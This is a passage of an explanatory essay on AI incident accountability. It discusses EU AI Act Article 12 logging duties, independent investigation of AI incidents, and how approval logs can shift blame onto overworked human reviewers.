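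Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the organisations that use it monitor its operation. Companies originally had to comply from August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

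Article 12 might not help the refund customers, because an agent that only handles duplicate charges probably isn't high-risk under the Act. Even for high-risk systems, the article requires a record of events but doesn't require the agent to declare its reasons. A complete log could include all 100 emails without showing whether the agent had misread or ignored the bank records.

The company under suspicion often holds most of the evidence, a separate weakness that independent investigation addresses. Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI, and the early assurance about patients' records came from OpenAI's own review. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack also depended on OpenAI for access. METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents. An investigator with a legal right to the evidence could choose which period to examine and order the company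 to preserve the model for reruns. She would also need to understand the evidence, and the Australian Computer Society has asked the government to set capability requirements for people who investigate serious AI incidents.

The Australian government released its review's recommendations but withheld the full report, so readers can't check how the reviewers reached their conclusions. Albanese suggested the report was withheld for national security reasons.

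### Blaming the person who signed

Detailed records also expose the people named in them to blame. If a user confirms a mandate for the wrong shoes without reading it, the company that built the shopping agent can later produce her signature. Or suppose the refund firm's gate sends 112 proposals a day to one reviewer, who has two hours for them. If she approves a fraudulent payment, the log will contain her name, the time and the word "approved", but it is less likely to include the fact that she had about a minute for each decision.

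A company could even design its records with this in mind, by asking for approvals that nobody can realistically refuse. The people who most influenced the outcome, by choosing the model, writing the agent's instructions and setting the staffing, might not appear in the day's log.

Users and reviewers can still bear some blame. Ayres and Balkin argue that people who publish a chatbot's claims about someone should take reasonable steps to check them, as long as such systems often make things up. If the systems become reliable enough, people may reasonably depend on them. The same reasoning suggests that a reviewer has a duty to check what she approves, but only as far as the firm gives her the time and information. A reviewer is at least partly at fault if she has ten minutes to spare and the conflicting bank record on her screen but approves a payment without looking.

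Ayres and Balkin also note that a warning doesn't excuse a manufacturer from product liability if it failed to take reasonable care in its design. A court could treat a user's signature the same way. The signature would show that she accepted the terms on the screen, but it wouldn't excuse a company whose agent regularly drafts the wrong terms or whose screen hides the important one.

Better records would make this easier to apply. The firm could log, with each approval, what the reviewer saw, how long she had, how many other cases were waiting, and how often she had refused a proposal without her manager overruling her. It could also record who set her workload and who approved the agent for use. Firms might keep fewer records to avoid liability, so courts and regulators would have to count missing records against the firm that should have kept them. If the log shows that the reviewer approved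 all 112 proposals every day for a month, with about a minute for each, it is evidence against whoever set her workload as well as against her.
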